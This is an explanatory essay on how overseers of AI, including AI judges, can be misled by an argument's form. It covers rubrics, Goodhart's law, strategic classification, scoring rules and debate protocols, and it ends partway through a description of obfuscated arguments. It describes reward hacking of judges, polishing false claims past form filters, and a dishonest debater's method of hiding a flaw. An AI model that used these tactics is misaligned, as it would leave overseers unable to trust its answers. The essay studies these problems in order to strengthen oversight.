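# Judging Arguments by Their Form as a Proxy for Their Truth in AI Oversight

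## What it means to judge an argument by its form

Judging an argument by its form means accepting or rejecting it because of how its author expresses it, without checking whether it is true. Form includes clarity, visible structure, hedges (wording like "probably" or "I think" that marks a claim as uncertain) and the mention of a test that could prove the claim wrong. The habit is old and common, and it matters for artificial intelligence because people, and AI systems working on their behalf, now have to decide whether to believe or reward answers that they could not have worked out themselves. The overseer is the person or AI system that makes this decision. A form filter is any rule an overseer uses to accept, reward or reject arguments based on their form.

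Suppose two students explain to a hurried overseer, who knows no physics, why an aircraft wing generates lift. The first writes that lift probably comes from the longer upper surface. Air going over the top has farther to travel, so it must move faster to rejoin the air below at the trailing edge, and faster air has lower pressure. This student also proposes a test, predicting that if a line of smoke is released ahead of the wing, the upper and lower parts will reach the trailing edge together. The second student writes only that lift has something to do with the wing turning the air, and that the distance doesn't really matter.

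Most overseers in that position would presumably choose the longer-path answer, which is wrong. Babinsky (2003), in *How do wings work?*, shows frames from a wind-tunnel film of this smoke test, and the smoke above the wing arrives clearly ahead of the smoke below. If the two arrived together, the wing would in theory produce no lift. NASA's *Equal Transit Theory Interactive*, a teaching page, adds that the speeds implied by the longer-path explanation give much less lift than engineers measure, and that a paper airplane flies although its top and bottom are the same length. A wing produces lift by bending the flow, so the student with the vague answer was right.

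In the University of Cambridge's *Airflow across a wing*, Babinsky reports that 95% of an audience has usually heard the wrong explanation of how wings produce lift, and only a handful know it is wrong. Babinsky says the explanation is popular because it is quick, sounds logical and gives the correct answer, that wings produce lift. It is also partly true, since the air above the wing does move faster and at lower pressure.

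The longer-path student's claim really is well-posed, meaning that its terms and scope are definite enough for a reader to say what would make it true. It is also falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. But it is false, and the overseer would have found that out by running the test instead of giving the student credit for including one.

### Why overseers of AI need shortcuts

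An overseer who has the tools and time to test a claim directly doesn't need to judge the argument for it by its form. Overseers of AI systems often lack both, because an AI agent may act faster than a person can review its work or may work outside the reviewer's expertise (*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, 2026). Scalable oversight is the research problem of supervising such systems reliably despite these limits. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) distinguishes two versions of it, a training method that makes honesty the system's best policy and a check at the time of use that catches false statements. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman describes the goal as trustworthy answers to factual questions that no human could otherwise answer, such as which molecules to try against a new disease.

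A judge is the overseer who reads arguments in an experiment or training run and gives a verdict or score. Language models now do much of this judging, and a model in this role is called an AI judge. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) calls such models scalable, low-cost proxies for humans. Developers also use the scores for training. A system produces several answers, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm makes the kinds of answer that scored higher more likely. If the judge mistakes some feature of form for quality, training will make that feature more common. Researchers call it reward hacking when the measured reward rises while the quality it stands for stays the same or falls.

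A rubric is a written list of criteria against which a judge scores an answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) counts verifiability among a rubric's defining properties, meaning that graders can apply each criterion independently and reproducibly. So two graders can agree that an answer shows its steps without either knowing whether the steps are sound.

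Debate is a protocol in which two systems argue against each other before a judge, often one weaker than they are. In Bowman's version, the debaters' rewards depend on the judge's confidence, so a judge who is 75% sure of answer A gives A's debater a small gain and B's a small loss. In consultancy, the comparison protocol, one system argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge can question it. Experimenters usually assign the consultant the right answer half the time (*Confirmation bias*, 2025).

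What an overseer needs from any of these arrangements is a truth advantage, which is the extent to which arguing for a true claim persuades more than arguing for a false one. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues measure it as

$$\log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}},$$

where $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability the judge gives the true answer after hearing a system argue for it, and $p_{\text{false}}$ the probability the judge gives the false answer after hearing a system argue for that instead. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 give about 0.29. If both advocates can display the same form, and the judge goes by form alone, the two probabilities are equal and the truth advantage is zero.

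### Telling form from content

Six features of form recur in rubrics and experiments. Each leaves open a question that only checking the content can answer.

| Feature | What the overseer can see in the text | What remains to check |
|---|---|---|
| Well-posedness | Definite terms and a definite scope | Whether the claim, so understood, is true |
| Hedging | "Probably", "in most cases", a stated confidence | Whether the evidence warrants that much doubt and no more |
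| Apparent falsifiability | A named observation that would contradict the claim | Whether the observation bears on the claim, and how it turns out |
| Explicit structure | Numbered steps, premises set apart from the conclusion | Whether each step follows |
| Clarity | Sentences that a non-specialist can follow | Whether the simple version is still the right one |
| Fluency | Smooth, idiomatic prose | Nearly everything |

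Clarity is close to what researchers call legibility, which is how easily a limited judge can follow and check an argument. The longer-path account of lift is clear, but it is hard to check without a wind tunnel.

Hedging is hard to place in the table because a hedge is partly content. "The method may improve performance in this basin" and "the method substantially and consistently improves performance" are different claims, and the same data can support one and not the other. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, use this sort of example to set two conditions for a valid judge. The verdict must stay the same when an edit doesn't affect what is being judged, and it must change when an edit does. Whether an edit matters depends on the criterion. A change of register is irrelevant to whether a claim overreaches its evidence, but decisive if the criterion is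 tone. The two conditions are independent, since a judge that always gives the same verdict meets the first perfectly without reading the text. When Chen and colleagues compared seven AI judges at a setting where the verdict stayed the same under about 94% of harmless edits, it changed under only about 32% of the edits that altered the strength of a claim.

Agreement with human labels also does not show that a judge is evaluating content. In five public label sets, a predictor given only surface form reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels. *JudgeProfile* (2026) breaks down the traits associated with AI judges' preferences. Assertiveness matched the preferred answer about 65% of the time, acknowledgment of limitations about 58%, and hedging 54%, compared with 50% by chance. Good answers may have more of these traits, so the figures do not prove that the judges favor the traits for bad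 reasons.

### A stated test as display and as check

The rule "state what would change your mind" can be a demand for substance, but it can also lead a writer to add a sentence that a judge credits just for being there.

In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in which four language models wrote research proposals with six required fields, including one for the result that would refute the hypothesis. An AI judge then compared the proposals in pairs. In an audit of 180 judgments, the judge found a difference in falsifiability in only 33, and falsifiability was the sole deciding dimension in just one. When the researchers put an obvious defect into the refutation field, the judge preferred the intact proposal in all 40 comparisons, so it was not ignoring the field. Nearly all the models had learned to fill it in acceptably. A requirement that almost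 every proposal meets does little to separate good ideas from bad ones, though it does give an experimenter a definite test to run. Wang and colleagues did not run the proposed tests, so their ranking measures how testable the proposals are, and a well-designed test of a false hypothesis can rank high.

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) count a check as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing an error when there is one, however the AI system answers. Their example is an organizer reviewing a conference schedule that an AI system claims is free of conflicts. If the schedule has J requirements and the organizer picks one at random to compare with fixed records, a faulty schedule fails with probability at least 1/J. Questions that only ask for clarification may guide later checks but add no evidence themselves.

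By that standard, a stated test can be worthless even when someone runs it. Our longer-path student might have offered to give up the theory if wings with a longer upper surface turned out to produce no lift. Such wings do produce lift, so the theory passes, but this test could not have exposed the mistake about arrival times, whereas the smoke test could. An overseer who cannot tell the two tests apart is still judging the argument by its form. Accurate evidence can mislead too. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that an overseer may verify the right proposition and still take away an interpretation that the AI system chose for strategic reasons.

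### False passes and false rejections

A false pass is a wrong claim that the filter accepts, and a false rejection is a correct claim that it rejects. The overseer of the two students makes both errors by accepting the claim about the longer path and rejecting the one about the turning of the air.

Assessing a filter requires measuring both its false-pass rate and its false-rejection rate, because rejecting everything reduces the first to zero and accepting everything reduces the second to zero. Zhang and colleagues include both rates in their definition of a certified review, which must keep the probability of accepting a false claim below one limit and the probability of accepting a true claim above another.

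Even when the checks are real, adding more makes a reviewer more likely to catch a false claim but also more likely to reject a true one. Suppose one in twenty requirements in a long schedule conflicts with the records, and a reviewer tests requirements at random and rejects the schedule at the first failure. Ten checks miss every conflict about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and forty-five checks reduce that to about 10%. But if the reviewer also sees a conflict where there is none in 2% of checks, a flawless schedule passes forty-five checks only about 40% of the time. These numbers are invented, but the same tradeoff arises whenever a reviewer can make this kind of mistake.

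When a judge gives graded scores, the same errors appear as scores that are too high or too low. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses rubrics to compute training reward. In one variant, the judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. One of the paper's medical rubrics concerns how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The essential criteria are the right dose (about 150 milliequivalents) and the right formula. Three more criteria, labeled important, are showing the calculation, using the patient's data and explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first. The last two items are an optional remark and a warning about overcorrection.

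Under the weights Gunjal and colleagues used (1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional, 0.9 for the warning), an answer that does everything except get the dose right earns 4.3 out of 5.3, or 0.81. An answer that gives only the correct dose earns 0.19. A doctor would want some of the medical information the second answer leaves out, but the question was how much to give, and the answer with the wrong amount scores about four times as high. Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the judge weigh all the criteria together in a single rating, which avoids this weighted sum.

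### Where such filters are in use

Few working systems judge by form alone, and they usually combine form and content in one score. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, has an AI judge mark the correctness of the result alongside methodological structure, organization, terminology and formal correctness. The judge has a reference solution to check the result against. *WHBench* (Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar, 2026) scores medical answers on 23 criteria, including the core clinical conclusion, worth 6 points, and appropriate uncertainty, worth 4. Two AI judges agreed far less about uncertainty than about whether an answer followed instructions (a kappa of 0.19 against 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This may be because the right amount of doubt depends on the medical facts, so a judge can't assess it by counting hedges.

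Prompts can include similar rules. *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) tested an instruction telling AI agents to name any conflict between their sources and to state remaining uncertainty in the final answer. The prompt also rules out the easiest way to look humble, which is to express doubt instead of answering.

Debate designers have tried to write the distinction between form and content into the rules. Debaters in Bowman's protocol must back factual claims with evidence the judge can inspect, such as a scientific paper or code that runs. The judge should stay at 50-50 if one debater was clearer and more cooperative and answered every point but never made a complete case. Bowman accepts that many debates will then end without a verdict, as long as the verdicts reached are right. The protocol therefore leaves many correct claims unaccepted in order to reduce false passes.

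Scientific peer review has also long judged form and truth together, and reviewers commonly rate a paper's clarity alongside its soundness. *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a rubric to the reviews, with marks for falsifiability, uncertainty handling and specific evidence. Its AI judge reads each review without the paper, so a reviewer who describes a precise, refutable flaw can earn the same marks whether or not the paper has that flaw.

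## When the form of an argument is evidence that it is true

Form can be decent evidence of truth. People who understand a subject presumably explain it more clearly, on average, than people who don't, and people who have checked their work can say what they checked. How much a filter based on form gains from this depends on what share of true claims and what share of false claims pass it.

Suppose that half of 1,000 claims are true, and that 80% of the true claims and 40% of the false ones are argued in good form. A filter that accepts only good form passes 400 true claims and 200 false ones, so an overseer who started at 50% can be two-thirds sure of any claim that passes. Now suppose the people or AI systems making the false claims learn what the filter rewards and polish their arguments until 95% of the false claims pass, while the true claims stay as they were.

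| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accepted claims that are true | Rejected claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before polishing | 400 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 67% | 25% |
| After polishing | 400 of 500 | 475 of 500 | 46% | 80% |

After the polishing, an overseer would do better to ignore the filter and guess at 50%. Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of evidence on a probability, shows where the turning point is:

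$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{false})}$$

The last fraction is 0.80/0.40 = 2 before the polishing and 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, after it. Good form counts in favor of a claim only while that fraction is above 1. If people making true claims polish just as hard and 95% of their claims pass too, the fraction is 1 and the filter neither helps nor harms. It does harm only when false claims get more polish than true ones. That could easily happen, because someone who is right may expect being right to be enough.

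The starting rate also matters. If only one claim in ten is true, an accepted claim has an 18% chance of being true, even when the arguments are unpolished. All these figures are invented, and finding the real pass rates would take experiments. Theory can help explain what would stop people from polishing arguments for false claims.

### Why good form has to cost more for false claims

The economics paper *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) studies this problem in hiring, where an employer cannot see how productive applicants will be and has to judge them by what they can show. Applicants can't choose some of these traits, such as age. Spence reserves the word "signal" for traits they can change at a cost, such as education. Every feature of an argument's form is a signal in this sense.

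In Spence's numerical example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2. Reaching education level *y* costs a low-productivity worker *y* and a high-productivity worker *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached some level *y*\* and 1 to everyone else. Low-productivity workers skip education if 1 > 2 − *y*\*, and high-productivity workers get it if 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold whenever *y*\* is between 1 and 2. If *y*\* is 1.5, for example, a low-productivity worker nets 0.5 with education and 1 without it, while a high-productivity worker nets 1.25 with it and 1 without it. So the employer can tell from education alone who is more productive, even though education doesn't change anyone's productivity.

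A signal works because it is harder to acquire for people who lack the quality it is meant to show. Spence points out that otherwise everyone would invest in it equally, and it would not help distinguish between them.

Suppose a new technology cuts the cost of education by 90% for both groups. At the old standard of 1.5, a low-productivity worker now pays 0.15 for a raise of 1, so everybody gets educated. The employer can separate the groups again by raising the standard to between 10 and 20, because productive workers still pay half as much. An overseer reading arguments probably can't raise the standard for clarity tenfold, because a paragraph can only get so clear. If the technology also makes the cost equal for both groups, no standard can separate them.

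Language models have made it much easier to produce good writing, and economists have started to study how this affects job applications. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examines the effect on labor markets. According to Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, the study is set on Freelancer.com, where employers receive about 60 applications within minutes of posting a job and so have good reason to rely on the writing. Cui, Dias and Ye studied the launch of an AI cover-letter tool on the same platform and found that applicants used it to help write 17% of all letters.

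*Labor market signals* (2026) reports that language models improve cover letters, most of all for weaker applicants, and that this makes the letters less informative. Applicants didn't get more interviews, though, because the improvement was mostly in standardized passages that recruiters gave little weight. Recruiters who learned about the AI use valued good human-written letters more. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a podcast episode from empiricrafting, the economist Bo Cowgill argues that generative AI can either flatten the differences between applicants or reveal skill more sharply, depending on the conditions. This fits Spence's condition, which is about the difference in costs and not their level. None of these studies is about whether a claim is true, so they bear on arguments only by analogy.

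Spence's employer also finds out how productive each worker is after hiring, so wrong beliefs about education don't last. Many overseers of AI lack this feedback, and one who never learns which claims were true could go on rewarding polish indefinitely.

Even a signal that works can hurt the people it is supposed to favor. The productive workers in the example above ended up with 1.25. If half the workers were in each group and nobody could signal, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.5.

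### Goodhart's law and its varieties

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms that can cause the collapse in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). They write *G* for the goal and *M* for the measure that stands in for it. For a form filter, *G* would be an argument's soundness and *M* its score for form.

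In regressional Goodhart, the measure is the goal plus noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for high noise. If soundness and noise are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, an argument that scores 2 points above average on form will be, on average, only 1 point above the mean in soundness. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no choice of measure avoids this. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, says regressional Goodhart seems to be the easiest variety to beat, because an overseer can use Bayes' rule to work out how much to discount a high score.

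Noise of this kind can't produce the 46% in the table. A better form score still means a sounder argument on average, though the difference is smaller than it appears. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers when the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, so that huge errors are more common than huge merit. An overseer who had a thousand arguments ranked by form and read only the top ten would face this problem if a few of them owed their scores to a phrase the judge wildly overrates.

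Extremal Goodhart happens when selection pushes the measure into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention that the relationship between wind speed and height changes above a certain layer of the atmosphere. Similarly, a paper with some hedges may be more careful than a paper with none, but a paper with a hedge in every clause isn't necessarily more careful still. Few such papers existed to learn from before people began rewarding hedging.

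In causal Goodhart, someone changes the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Clear writing and correct claims go together partly because both come from knowing the subject, but an editor can improve the writing without adding knowledge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Suppose longer answers are better only because informative answers tend to be long. A model trained to predict quality may learn to reward length, and selecting by its scores will produce longer answers that are no better.

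Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own aims. In the standard example, which may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. The polished false claims are another example, since their writers wanted acceptance and the overseer wanted truth. Training an AI system on a judge's scores deliberately sets up the same situation. The training experiments discussed later address whether trained systems exploit it.

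### The filter as a game

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives a way to work out when hiding the rule, or making it stricter, would solve the problem. Its opening example is a school that admits students by the number of books in their parents' home, which correlates strongly with success at school. Parents who know the rule can fill an attic with books nobody reads.

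The game has two players, Jury and Contestant. There is a set of possible inputs $X$, a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over them, a correct label $h(x)$ for each input, which is 1 or −1, and a cost $c(x,y)$ of changing input $x$ into input $y$. It goes like this:

1. Jury, who knows $h$, $\mathcal{D}$ and $c$, publishes a rule $f$ that labels each input 1 (accept) or −1 (reject).
2. Contestant, who knows all of that and the rule, chooses a function $\Delta$ that turns each input $x$ into $\Delta(x)$.

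Their payoffs are

$$\text{Jury: } \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[h(x)=f(\Delta(x))\right] \qquad \text{Contestant: } \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[f(\Delta(x))-c(x,\Delta(x))\right]$$

Jury wants the altered input to get the label that the original deserved. Contestant gains 2 by turning a rejection (−1) into an acceptance (1), so it will alter a rejected input whenever a version that Jury would accept costs less than 2. Hardt and colleagues define the strategic maximum as the best payoff Jury can get against such a Contestant.

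Suppose arguments get a form score from 0 to 10. All true claims start above 5, all false ones start at 5 or below, and each extra point costs Contestant 0.5. At that cost, Contestant can raise a score by anything less than 4 points. If Jury accepts everything above 5, it accepts every false claim that started above 1. If Jury raises the threshold to 9, only claims that started above 5 can reach it, so the threshold again separates true claims from false ones perfectly. But if a language model lowers the cost to 0.2 a point, Contestant can raise a score by almost 10 points. Jury would then need a threshold of 15, but the scale stops at 10.

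Raising the bar also requires more effort from honest authors. An author whose true claim started at 6 needs 1.5 units of effort to bring it to 9. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) distinguishes the least effort a qualified person would need to get accepted from the effort that person actually makes. The two differ when a qualified person gives up, which in oversight would mean that nobody bothers to put a correct claim in the required form.

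Hardt and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can get as close as Jury likes to the strategic maximum if the costs are "separable", which roughly means that reaching a given state has its own cost, such as the cost of buying enough books to own 100. For more general costs, even getting near the maximum is intractable unless P = NP. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) argues that separable costs are unrealistic, since they imply that for any two inputs, changing one into the other is free in at least one direction. That seems unlikely to hold for arguments, since making a vague claim precise takes work, and making a precise claim more readable may too.

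Hardt and colleagues say that keeping the rule secret is not a robust solution, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from outcomes. The usual model assumes that Contestant knows the rule exactly, while *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies the case where Contestant must estimate it from examples. An AI system in training gets a score for every answer it produces, so it has about as good a chance to infer the rule as anyone could.

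The game also assumes that an input's unaltered features determine its correct label *h*. If those features describe only form, no rule can tell a true argument from a false one that looks the same. A cleverer rule can at best give an overseer the accuracy that judging by form had before anyone gamed it.

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and it beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming. Their cost function reflects the revenue a spammer loses by changing a message. For example, removing a link to malware is expensive because the spammer sent the message to spread that link. An overseer would want features like that link, which the author of a false claim can't change without defeating the claim's purpose.

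### Hedges and scoring rules

If a judge gives credit for "probably" and nobody scores the hedge against the outcome, someone making a false claim can add the word as easily as anyone else. By Spence's reasoning, the judge shouldn't learn anything from it. The hedge also protects the person making the claim, since "probably" is compatible with either outcome. Experiments on how hedges affect judges come later.

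An overseer can put a price on hedging by asking for a probability and comparing it with what happens. A scoring rule turns that comparison into a number. The rule is proper if agents get the best score they can expect by reporting what they really believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, which is a loss, so lower is better. It equals $(a-q)^2$, where $q$ is the reported probability and $a$ is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that believes a claim with probability $p$ and reports $q$ expects to lose

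$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2 = p(1-p)+(p-q)^2$$

The agent's report affects only the last term, which is zero when $q=p$. An agent that believes 0.9 and reports 0.9 expects a loss of 0.09. If it hedges down to 0.6, the expected loss doubles to 0.18. If it exaggerates to complete certainty, the expected loss rises only to 0.10, because 1 is closer to 0.9 than 0.6 is and the penalty grows with the square of the distance.

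A proper score rewards an agent for reporting its probabilities honestly, but it doesn't give the agent knowledge. In the example with 1,000 claims, an agent that says 0.5 every time is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often the claims are true, but its answers don't help anyone tell the true claims from the false ones. Its expected loss is 0.25 per claim, so the Brier score still ranks it below an agent that knows something about the claims.

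*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) built this into the training of a language model. The model gives an answer and a confidence, and its reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier loss. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model reports $p$ as its confidence, the expected reward is $p-p(1-p)=p^2$, so the answer most likely to be right always has the highest expected reward. An answer that is certainly wrong, given with a confidence of zero, has no Brier loss, but its reward is only 0.

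Whether the reward favors correct answers depends on which proper scoring rule the trainer picks. The logarithmic score is proper, but it has no upper limit on the loss. Under it, an honest answer with an even chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0, so the model does better by being wrong. Damani and colleagues therefore require a bounded rule.

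They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on questions that require it to combine facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They measured calibration by the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. With the Brier term the gap was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for ordinary training on correctness, and accuracy was almost the same (62.1% against 63.0%). The improvement carried over to other kinds of question, but a lot of miscalibration remained. The gap there was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for ordinary training and 0.40 for the model before either kind of training.

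All of this requires someone to know the right answer. Damani and colleagues compared each answer with a stored one. Brier rewards in more recent work also need a known answer, including the one in *RL-ARC* (2026) and the one that *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) uses as a baseline. If nobody ever learns the answer to a question, the reward can't be computed because $a$ is unknown.

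Using the judge's verdict instead would make $a$ equal 1 whenever the judge accepts the claim. An agent that thinks a claim has a 30% chance of being true and a 90% chance of being accepted would then get its best expected score by reporting 0.9. The rule would still be proper, but the agent would be giving an honest forecast of the judge's verdict, not of whether the claim is true.

### Falsifiability before and after the test

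The idea that a good theory should specify what would refute it comes largely from the philosopher Karl Popper. In *Science as Falsification*, Popper (1963) explains that he wanted to distinguish science from pseudoscience, knowing that science often errs and that pseudoscience may happen to be right. He was not asking when a theory is true, or even when it is acceptable.

Popper's model was Einstein's theory of gravitation, which predicted that stars close to the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. Finding no such shift would have refuted the theory. Astrologers, by contrast, made predictions so vague that they could hardly fail. Popper counted a confirmation only if it came from a real attempt to refute the theory, using a prediction that people would not have expected to come true without the theory. Einstein's theory was as falsifiable before the eclipse expedition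 took its photographs as it was afterwards, but only afterwards had it survived this test.

If no one runs any tests, a preference for falsifiable claims can favor claims that are less likely to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that for Popper, the more content a theory has, the more testable and the less probable it is. "Unemployment will fall by between 0.3 and 0.4 points next year" is easier to refute than "unemployment will fall next year", and it can't be more probable, because whenever it is true the broader claim is true too. Popper wanted bold theories anyway and expected tests to eliminate the false ones, but an overseer who rewards boldness without running tests has no such filter. Precision might still be a signal of knowledge, since a well-informed author can make narrow predictions more safely than an ignorant one, but only if somebody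 checks the predictions. Otherwise they don't meet Spence's condition, because an ignorant author risks nothing by making them.

Checking may not be enough either. In *Falsifiability*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) imagine that Alice wants to know which colors of ball are in an urn, and Bob may or may not have looked inside. Alice follows Popper and requires Bob to declare at least one color impossible. She pays him for this and fines him if a ball of that color is drawn. Say there are ten colors, the payment is worth 1 to Bob and the fine costs him 8. If Bob knows nothing, he can pick a color at random. Whatever is in the urn, his chance of being caught is one in ten, so he expects to gain 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Alice could deter him by raising the fine above 10, but that would also deter an expert who had looked and seen equal numbers of all ten colors.

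Olszewski and Sandroni prove a much more general version, in which Alice collects data forever and can make the fine as large as she likes. Because Bob chooses which predictions to make, he can know nothing and still pick falsifiable theories at random in such a way that the data, whatever they turn out to be, will probably never refute him. Testing is still possible under a different contract they construct, based on a new way of refuting theories, which informed experts accept and ignorant ones refuse. Their *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (2008) adds that tests exist that ignorant forecasters can't pass, but they have to use what the forecaster would predict in circumstances that haven't arisen yet. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) defend Popper's criterion, arguing that it can identify worthless theories if the informed expert can get more information.

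Anyone who uses falsifiability as a mark of quality can end up passing bad theories and rejecting good ones. Norton (2025), in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, notes that the flat-earth theories of the nineteenth century were easy to falsify, since their maps made the distance from South Africa to South America far too long. Dowsers' claims to detect underground water are also falsifiable, and in 1986 the German government funded a test of 500 dowsers. Atomic theory would have been wrongly rejected, because for most of its history its supporters said that atoms were too small to detect, which made it unfalsifiable at the time. Norton concludes that a claim should be judged by how strongly the evidence supports it, and that no simple criterion can replace looking at the evidence. Popper rejected that view of evidence, but could have agreed that falsifiability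 alone doesn't make a theory worth believing.

### When a form filter is worth using

The best argument for form filters is that they save checking time, which they can do even if good form isn't a sign of truth. Suppose an overseer needs one hour to check a well-posed claim with a named test, and five hours to check a vague one, mostly spent working out what it means. In 20 hours the overseer can check 20 well-posed claims or 4 vague ones. If half the claims are true, the overseer confirms about 10 true claims by checking well-posed ones and about 2 by checking vague ones. If polishing lowers the share of true claims among those accepted to 46%, the 20 hours still yield about 9. This benefit depends on the claims really being easier to check, because an hour spent on a named test that has no bearing on the claim is wasted.

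Requiring definite claims also rules out the astrologer's tactic of being vague. Nobody can refute a claim that has no settled meaning, or compute a Brier score for it. Norton thinks falsifiability is the wrong criterion for science, but he allows that a lack of it may be a symptom of weak evidence or of an effort to avoid refutation.

Checks can restore the difference in costs that Spence's argument depends on, even if the overseer tests only some claims. Suppose an accepted claim earns its author 1 point and the overseer tests one accepted claim in ten. The test refutes 70% of the false claims it is used on and mistakenly refutes 5% of the true ones. If a refuted claim loses its author 14 points instead of earning 1, an accepted true claim has an expected value of 0.995 − 0.07 = 0.925 points. An accepted false claim has an expected value of 0.93 − 0.98 = −0.05 points, so the author no longer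 gains by polishing a false claim to get it accepted.

That only works if the test can expose the error, and the urn example suggests that the author shouldn't choose the test. The result also has to affect the author's reward. If the system has already been rewarded by the time an overseer discovers its mistake, its next false claim will be just as well polished. Where the overseer can't check any claims of the relevant kind, the arrangement depends on habits learned from checkable questions carrying over to uncheckable ones. Damani and colleagues found that calibration partly carried over, but they tested this on questions whose answers they knew.

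True claims must also be able to meet the standard with reasonable effort. Some can't, because the only good argument for them is too long or tangled for the judge to follow. A dishonest system can exploit this by making its own arguments equally hard to check. The next section covers these cases.

Finally, the overseer has to keep measuring how many true and false claims pass, because those numbers change as authors learn. This means checking some rejected claims too, even though the accepted ones are those people will act on. In the opening example, checking only accepted claims would reveal the drop from 67% to 46%, but not how many true claims were rejected. A random sample of 50 rejected claims would include about 40 true ones.

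## True claims that are hard to argue for

Debate is meant to let an overseer judge arguments that are too long to read in full. An opponent looks for the weakest step, and the overseer judges only that step. If a capable opponent can't find a bad step, the overseer can presumably trust the rest of the argument.

Debate works only if an honest opponent can show that a bad argument is bad. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, trace this assumption to the 2018 paper that proposed debate, which noted that lying must be harder than refuting a lie. They find the assumption worrying because it may or may not hold in any particular setting.

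### Defeaters have defeaters

Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* states a form of the assumption that doesn't require breaking arguments into steps. It starts from Stuart Armstrong's conjecture that there are no "indescribable hellworlds", meaning that someone could always explain to a human what is wrong with a terrible outcome. If that is right, an overseer could avoid the worst options with a reliable source of "defeaters", which are explanations of why a proposal is bad. But an AI system trained to argue against proposals would learn to produce convincing objections to good ones too. Demski therefore adds that "defeaters have defeaters". If an objection is bad, there is an explanation of why, and the same goes for objections to that explanation.

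In Demski's version of debate, the players take turns and a human judges each contribution as it arrives. A player who convincingly defeats the previous argument gains 1 point, and the other player loses 2. A player who then concedes loses no more points. In Demski's example, someone asks what to do with a $100 bill they found. One AI system suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that the person may have to move somewhere that doesn't allow pets, and suggests donuts for the office. The first answers that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are health-conscious, and the second concedes.

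Suppose an objection has convinced the judge, but the opponent has a chance *q* of convincingly rebutting it. The objector then expects to score 1 − 2*q*, so objecting is worthwhile only when *q* is below one half. If opponents can usually rebut bad objections but usually can't rebut good ones, players do best by being honest.

Suppose instead that every argument is open to some objection that would convince the judge. Honest arguments are then no safer than dishonest ones, and a player who distrusts the opponent does best to concede early. Honest players also concede early, since they have nothing to object to, so the overseer can't learn much from a short debate. In a later edit, Demski accepts that if a dishonest player can keep arguing forever, a human judge can't distinguish honest from dishonest play.

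A judge may reject a good argument after falling for a bad objection, or accept a bad argument because nobody can find its flaw.

### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe tests of debate with human debaters and judges, on physics problems too hard for the judges. Dishonest debaters could evade questions or change what they meant by a word halfway through. The researchers changed the rules to stop this, but found no fix for obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a flaw that neither debater can locate.

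Their formal example shows how to build one. Suppose a dishonest debater has to defend a false claim, F.

1. The debater picks a statement A that, as far as either side knows, has an even chance of being true.
2. The debater claims that A is true and that A implies F. Because F is false, exactly one of these claims is false, but neither side knows which.
3. The debater defends each of the two claims in the same way, using a new even-chance statement for each. There are now four claims, and still exactly one is false.
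4. The debater repeats this as often as necessary. Seven rounds produce 128 claims, one of them false.

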